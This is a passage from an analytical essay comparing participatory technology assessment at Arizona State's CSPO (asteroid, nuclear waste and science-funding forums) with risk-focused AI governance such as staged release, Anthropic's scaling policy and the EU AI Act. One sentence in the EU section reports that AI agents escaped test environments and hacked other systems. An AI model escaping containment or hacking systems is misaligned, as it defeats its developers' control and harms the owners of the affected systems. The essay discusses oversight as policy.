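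*Policy Pathways, Policy Networks, and Citizen Deliberation* (Jason Delborne and colleagues, 2013) examines how organisers tried to get the American results to policymakers. ECAST learned from such work, which Kaplan and colleagues cite to explain why they added steps to build relationships with decision-makers instead of approaching them with a finished report.

The comparison with NASA supports that lesson. NASA had a decision to make, a deadline and a manager, Kessler, who was willing to defend the project to doubtful colleagues. The 2008 and 2009 forums had none of these. The climate project had about twenty times as many participants as NASA's, but its size did not make up for what it lacked.

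### Is participation too weak?

Critics can fairly point out that nobody has to follow a forum's recommendations. From 2015 to 2018, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration funded a project on preparing for extreme weather, in which 489 people took part at eight locations. Some local planning authorities used the results, but many did not. ECAST had finished designing and scheduling five forums on nuclear waste, which the Department of Energy had agreed to, but a change of president led to their cancellation. NASA has not repeated its experiment. Farooque acknowledges that other federal agencies have paid for larger projects but have not used them to make programme or administrative decisions.

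CSPO replies that forums are meant to inform elected and appointed officials, who remain accountable for the decision. That is a good reason not to make the results binding, particularly when the participants are not a representative sample, but an agency should still respond to them. It could promise in advance to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation, which would leave it free to decide but make the forum harder to ignore.

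The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs an independent news site about the agency, attacked the asteroid project in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made* (Cowing, 2015). He asked whether participants had seen any material critical of the mission, which many planetary scientists and members of Congress opposed. He also wrote that the results had come after the decision, but added in an update that NASA had reportedly received some of them beforehand.

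Cowing was wrong about when NASA chose between A and B, but he was right that it had already decided to have a mission. Kessler recalls that the team focused on how to capture an asteroid rather than why. When ECAST's social scientists drafted broader questions, some NASA managers took the questions as a challenge to the whole mission, and Kessler had to calm the managers down. Participants could not vote to spend the money on something else, though according to Farooque they raised twice as many plausible problems in governing planetary defence as their background material had mentioned.

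Kaplan and colleagues concede that NASA's priorities had narrowed the forums' framing, and ECAST changed its method. In 2017 a Harvard team planning an outdoor experiment on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth asked for a public deliberation on its research. ECAST was wary of helping to promote a disputed experiment, so it found separate funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, widened the subject to all research on reflecting sunlight, and let participants answer that such research should not go ahead.

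The project was more independent but less influential, because no particular decision depended on it, and it had no traceable impact. This is a dilemma for CSPO, since an agency is most likely to use a forum when it has helped write the questions, which is also when outsiders have most reason to distrust the answers. One way to reduce the problem would be for a body such as Congress to pay for the forum and choose its subject, with the agency making the decision required to take part. ECAST's founders originally wanted Congress to have its own participatory assessment office, but Congress never created one.

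Cost is a weaker objection. ECAST told NASA that a pilot would cost under $200,000, or at most about $1,075 for each person who attended. An opinion poll would be far cheaper per person, but would not give people a day to learn about the options. The sum was also tiny compared with the cost of a space mission, which was more than a billion dollars. It would be harder to justify for a small town or a minor regulation. Holding forums online only partly answers the objection. Doing so during the pandemic let ECAST reach people over a wider area, but the forums still needed facilitators and notetakers, and the team thought them a poor substitute for meeting in person.

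Deliberation may also fail when people understand each other but want different things. In *Where Are the Politics in Responsible Innovation?* (2014), Michiel van Oudheusden argued that advocates of responsible innovation pay too little attention to power, including who gets to define the problem and whose arguments count. In *Limits to Responsible Innovation* (2016), Evelien de Hoop and colleagues studied a biofuel project in southern India, where conflicting interests and unequal power hindered the open cooperation that responsible innovation calls for. They concluded that responsible innovators must sometimes be prepared not to innovate.

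ECAST's forums largely avoid this kind of conflict because they limit the number of participants with a strong interest in the outcome. Its organisers say that such people already have lobbying and public hearings, and would dominate the discussions. Limiting their number is sensible if an official wants to know what uncommitted citizens think, but it does little to settle a dispute between a company and the people living next to its plant, who would have to bargain over compensation, safeguards or a right to refuse. ECAST's workshops bring interested parties in to advise on the questions, but give them no way to reach a settlement. The option to reject a technology, which ECAST added after the NASA project, partly addresses de Hoop and colleagues' point, although officials can still ignore what participants choose.

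### Nuclear waste and the future of American science

Nuclear waste is a good test of these limits, since the whole country benefits from moving it but one community has to live with it. CSPO revived the cancelled project in 2023, this time within Arizona, and held forums there in 2025. According to CSPO's *Participatory Technology Assessment*, the aim is to show how one state views nuclear technology and its waste, as the government looks for places that will consent to store it. CSPO's description gives no results. A statewide forum could help establish fair terms for choosing a site, but it cannot consent for the town eventually chosen.

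In its largest current project, CSPO returns to its founding complaint that the country measures spending on research better than the benefits of research. American Science@250, named for the 250th anniversary of the United States, asks the public how the government should organise research. It began in November 2025 with a panel discussion and workshop in Washington, and CSPO held small discussions with members of the public in Boston, Phoenix and rural West Virginia in May 2026. Participants in these discussions valued the practical benefits of research, but many also thought science worth funding for its own sake, a view that fits poorly with the argument of "Saving Science". They had little confidence in the federal government's ability to make decisions about science.

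On 3 October 2026, CSPO and its partners held full forums in Boston, Charleston and Phoenix, with 77, 75 and 86 participants, according to CSPO. Each participant received a $200 gift card. The organisers asked them which research should have priority, who should carry it out, who should decide on funding and who should oversee the system. The speaker of West Virginia's House of Delegates and the mayor of Phoenix spoke at the events, a sign that the forums reached elected officials. CSPO is still analysing the answers and plans to present early results at a workshop in early 2027 and publish a final report that May. No government body has announced a response.

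Hostetler and colleagues hope the project will produce "a compelling public mandate" for connecting science more directly to people's needs. It cannot do that, because the organisers chose the 238 participants for their diversity and not as a statistical sample. CSPO also has a long-standing position on the subject, and this time it chose the questions itself, and part of the money came from Arizona State's own innovation funds. The project is therefore free of the pressure that the asteroid forums faced from NASA's priorities, but no agency has committed to using the results in a decision.

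## Artificial intelligence and the contrast with risk-focused governance, 2014 to 2026

### CSPO's own work on AI

CSPO has done far less on artificial intelligence (AI) than on nuclear waste or research funding. Its closest work to a full project on an AI product was a set of citizen forums on driverless vehicles, which it ran in 2019 with Missions Publiques, a Paris organisation that specialises in public consultation. More than 300 people took part in Boston, Washington, Phoenix and Buffalo, according to CSPO's *Our Driverless Futures*. They spent the day working through cards that described possible futures and the groups with a stake in them, as CSPO's *A Bright Start to Our Driverless Futures* (2019) explains.

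Worldwide, 945 people joined these dialogues in 15 cities. Participants everywhere were optimistic about driverless travel, but they trusted vehicles less as automation increased. CSPO planned to present the results at transport conferences in Montreal and Singapore and to work with local planners, but it does not name any decision that the forums informed.

In October 2020 CSPO led the American part of a consultation on the future of the internet that covered more than 75 countries. CSPO aimed for about 100 American participants, who would meet online for four hours a day for two days. AI was the subject of one of the eight sessions, according to CSPO's *We the Internet*. CSPO's briefing (2020) explained how machine learning works and discussed who is responsible for its results.

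CSPO's programme hardly changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Of the ten events CSPO listed between then and January 2024, only a panel on manufacturing touched on AI. CSPO also hosted a seminar on responsible AI in December 2023 by Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State's School for the Future of Innovation in Society, but the ideas came from his own research.

The pattern continued in 2026, when two of the eight events that CSPO listed from February to September concerned AI. One was a talk about software that uses a language model to find sponsors' influence in health research, described in Arizona State University's *Influence Mapper* (2026). That is a use of AI in science policy rather than a way of governing AI. The public engagement projects in CSPO's summer newsletter, *From the Director*, deal with carbon removal, reflecting sunlight, nuclear waste and the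 organisation of American research.

The other event, a September workshop, was about helping communities hold their own assemblies on AI. It was part of the Citizens' Track, an initiative to connect local discussions with international AI governance. Mahmud Farooque of CSPO took part, but the proposal came from outside CSPO. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) attributes the white paper to authors from the university and three other organisations.

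CSPO has never run a forum to inform a specific decision about a leading AI model, so its relevance to AI governance depends on methods that others could use and on people who learned them at Arizona State. With about a dozen staff, it cannot cover every technology, and its methods may be better suited to nuclear waste.

### Miles Brundage's dissertation

The most important of those people is Miles Brundage, who earned his doctorate at Arizona State. Guston chaired his doctoral committee, and Fisher was also a member. Brundage helped lead discussions at the asteroid forum in Phoenix in 2014. Around the same time, he and Guston studied responsible innovation as an intellectual movement and found that it had developed mostly separately from the discussion of AI governance.

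In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) tried to bring the two together. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The same language model can produce poetry, software or propaganda, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Copies are easy to make and spread quickly, but only a few organisations have the skills and computing power to build the best systems.

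Brundage assessed the field on the four dimensions of responsible innovation and found it weak on all of them. For anticipation, he compared AI with energy, where government agencies publish regular data and climate scientists compare scenarios in a common framework, and found no equivalent in AI. A 2005 collection on the next 25 years of AI mentioned neural networks only in passing, although they came to dominate the field within about a decade.

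On reflexivity, Brundage cited a survey in which AI researchers wrongly assumed that their colleagues shared their expectations about the pace of progress. Efforts at inclusion concentrated on the profession's lack of women and ethnic minorities, a focus he considered important but too narrow. He thought the White House's 2016 AI workshops, which consisted largely of lectures and questions, compared unfavourably with the asteroid forums. On responsiveness, organisations had published many principles, but he found little sign that these had changed how researchers worked.

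Brundage then tried some foresight methods. In February 2017 he and Shahar Avin, of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, brought together about three dozen specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, machine learning and counterterrorism for two days to discuss how people might misuse AI. The participants also completed a survey on which countermeasures would be useful and practical. The resulting report, published in 2018, warned about fake media in general. But the participants had not considered one of its worst forms, "revenge porn" made with face-swapping software, which soon appeared.

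The 11 participants in a scenario workshop in Oxford that June chose two open questions: whether AI developers would compete or cooperate, and how far governments would treat AI as a matter of national security. Combining the possible answers gave four possible worlds. In one, countries might develop AI together, as they collaborate on particle physics at CERN, the European laboratory. Separating the questions was useful because people had often assumed that government control of AI would mean rivalry between countries. However, choosing the questions took so long that the participants never turned their notes into full scenarios.

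Brundage had expected the workshop to make participants less confident in their forecasts, but their average confidence barely changed, from 58.75 out of 100 before the workshop to 58.59 afterwards. The group was too small to support a firm conclusion. Some participants said they had started to consider a wider range of futures.

All nine experts surveyed thought AI research was mostly or fully open, but they disagreed about how open it should be. Two wanted it completely open, one mostly open, two an even mixture of open and closed, and four mostly closed.

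### GPT-2 and the decision to publish

Openness became a practical question in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable text. Brundage, who by then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the announcement, which warned that people could use the system for disinformation. OpenAI released small versions first and the largest in November. This "staged release" gave researchers time to study misuse and let OpenAI stop if it chose to. A free website was running the largest version less than an hour after its release.

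Brundage used the case to argue that AI researchers needed norms for deciding what to publish. Deciding after publication is too late, because nobody can recall a model that others have copied. Laboratories also have to coordinate, since one laboratory's restraint achieves little if another releases something similar. Some developers took up the idea. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, for example, used a staged release for their own language model, GROVER.

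Staged release resembles the step-by-step approach that Guston and Sarewitz recommended in 2002. It works best when a system is expensive to build, because few others can copy it in the meantime. It also depends on small versions revealing the dangers of large ones. OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that its caution had worked or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

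Brundage explored inclusion much less than anticipation. His workshops relied mainly on experts, and most participants in Oxford were white men. He acknowledged this problem and warned that, without wider participation, better foresight could "entrench power" instead of steering AI towards broad benefits. He named the asteroid forums as an inspiration for the AI community.

CSPO can claim only part of this work. Brundage wrote much of the dissertation while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on long-term risks, which hosted the scenario workshop. Scenario planning came from the oil company Shell. The committee approved the dissertation in April 2018, ten months before the GPT-2 announcement, so Brundage's main example came from his work at OpenAI. Guston and his colleagues gave him the framework for judging AI governance and a concern with public participation.

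Brundage stayed at OpenAI until October 2024, leading its policy research and later advising on its readiness for more advanced AI. He now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. Someone who knew CSPO's ideas well thus reached an influential position, but this doesn't show that OpenAI adopted those ideas. The idea of outside auditing also has many sources besides CSPO, including finance and aviation.

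### How risk-focused governance works

Risk-focused governance starts from severe harms. A developer or regulator identifies one, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon, tests whether the model has the necessary abilities, and requires stronger safeguards if it does.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this through its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic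 also has a conflict of interest because it writes the thresholds, runs many of the tests and loses business if it delays a model.

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a shared account of the evidence on AI's malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects, such as those on jobs, but does not recommend policies. More than 100 experts contribute to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It partly fills the gap that Brundage identified when he compared AI with energy. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", similar to the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments that act early may choose unnecessary or ineffective measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

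The European Union has gone further by giving a regulator power over developers. Under its AI Act, companies must assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

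| | CSPO's approach | Risk-focused governance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a problem | Any important social outcome, including who benefits | Mainly severe harms, such as attacks using biological weapons |
| Who decides | Officials and researchers, after hearing from citizens | Developers, and regulators where the law gives them power |
| What evidence triggers action | Citizens' reasons and preferences, scenarios, studies of earlier technologies | Tests of dangerous abilities, incidents, the computing power used in training |
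| What anyone can enforce | Nothing, unless an agency commits itself | Company policies depend on the company; EU law allows fines and market restrictions |

The greatest difference, shown in the last row, is that officials can ignore a forum, whereas the Commission can demand information from a company and punish a refusal. However, a precise test can lead people to mistake a narrow question for the whole problem. For example, a model could pass every weapons test and still put thousands of translators out of work.

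### Is participation too slow?

AI has improved so quickly that a forum's results may be out of date by the time they arrive. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

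That rise took 13 months, whereas NASA's asteroid project took about 17 months from agreement to full report. If a similar project on freelance work had begun in October 2025, it would publish its report in March 2027. Its participants would have met in May 2026 and been briefed on much weaker systems. ECAST's usual procedure takes even longer.

The comparison is a little unfair to forums. NASA had interim results after about eight months, in time for its decision. The index also measures ability rather than how quickly employers change their practices, and people's views on what society owes to workers who lose their jobs probably change more slowly than test scores. Still, such a project could not advise a company or regulator that has to decide within weeks whether to release a model.

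Shorter formats help only partly. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) describes conversations of one and a half to three hours, open to anyone. These are quick to organise, but they attract people who are already interested and leave little time to question experts, so an official would have good reason to give them less weight than a full forum.

A better reply is that governments can prepare early. They could recruit a standing panel of citizens, teach its members the basics and call them together for a weekend when a decision comes up. Most of the time in an ECAST project is spent on raising money, recruiting people and writing material, not on deliberation. Brundage's experience supports preparing early, since the 2017 workshop on misuse examined machine-written disinformation before OpenAI had to decide about GPT-2. But that was an expert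 workshop, and nobody has shown that a standing citizens' panel would work as well for AI.

Slowness is a problem for law too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but did not gain its powers over general-purpose models until more than five years later. Companies can change their own policies faster because they can act alone, but this also makes those policies easier to weaken.

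Setting a risk threshold also requires value judgements. Evaluators can estimate how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but they cannot determine from test data how much extra risk the public should accept in return for better medical research. The disagreement among Brundage's nine experts over openness illustrates this. Citizens have as much right as engineers to a say on such questions, particularly when they would bear the risk without sharing in the profits.

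Finally, less severe harms matter too. The index's rapid rise is a reason to ask freelancers and their clients what they want, even if none of the models involved could help to build a weapon. Maynard made a similar point at the CSPO seminar when he described "orphan risks", such as ethical problems and unintended consequences, that organisations neglect because they are complicated. *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (ASU News, 2024) also reports that he called for "agile regulation" to keep pace with the technology. Yet he said that society could only steer transformative AI, not stop it, which rules out in advance an answer that participants in ECAST's later forums were free to give.

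### What nanotechnology can teach

Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation in 2023 that AI developers should learn from nanotechnology. Both fields raised fears about jobs and human survival. The most extreme fear about nanotechnology was "gray goo", tiny robots that would turn everything on Earth into copies of themselves. According to Maynard and Dudley, people working on nanotechnology involved outside experts, campaigners and the public early, which laid the foundation for the field to thrive. They found AI "much more exclusionary", saying that the White House consulted chief executives and the Senate preferred technical witnesses.

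Their history is useful, but it does not establish that participation was the reason nanotechnology avoided a public backlash. Maynard had helped lead the American government's work on the technology's risks, so he was partly judging his own efforts. The field may have avoided a backlash mainly because its most frightening products never appeared and its real ones were often invisible parts of familiar goods. Congress could also require attention to social concerns because it was paying for much of the research. Private companies pay for most work on leading AI models, so a government that wants the same influence needs regulation or purchasing power.

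Nordmann's objection, that nobody can judge a transformed future by today's values, might seem even stronger for AI than for nanotechnology. A later defence of anticipatory ethics answers it by limiting the inquiry to plausible extensions of existing AI systems, operating in roughly the present economy and legal system. Within those limits, people should look for particular dangers and opportunities, but they need not predict how everything will turn out. For example, researchers warned early that software trained on past decisions could discriminate against minorities, and their warnings probably reduced the harm by leading developers to test for bias.

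This defence also points to an advantage of AI over nanotechnology. Developers can change how a model behaves before releasing it, so ethical advice can affect the product directly. That makes CSPO's idea of placing social scientists in laboratories more promising for AI, provided they work with the people who control training and release. But the defence does not settle whether anyone can usefully discuss a future with radically more capable AI.

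People who focus on severe risks would reply that governments need to prepare for such a system. Taking small steps and learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are survivable. A city can correct bad rules for driverless cars after a few crashes, though not without harm, but nobody can correct an engineered pandemic in the same way or withdraw a dangerous model once copies are in circulation. Maynard recognised this problem in his seminar when he asked what happens if AI's consequences arrive faster than people can invent solutions. For harms of this kind, someone needs the authority to delay a release on incomplete evidence, without first organising a forum.

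### Combining the two

The approaches fit together best if citizens help set the rules before an emergency and specialists apply them. A regulator could ask a standing panel of citizens how much risk is acceptable, which benefits would justify it and who should have to prove that a model is safe. Specialists would turn the panel's answers into tests and thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold, the regulator would act at once, and the panel would later review the decision and the rule. If the regulator departed from the panel's advice, it would have to publish its reasons.

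The panel could not determine whether a model can design a virus, and its members would need independent briefings so that AI companies did not control what they heard. It would also have to meet regularly, since a threshold set one year might be outdated the next. The existing kind of forum would still suit slower decisions, such as where driverless taxis may operate or how schools should use AI. In those cases, the people affected know things that a laboratory test cannot measure, and officials can usually correct their mistakes.
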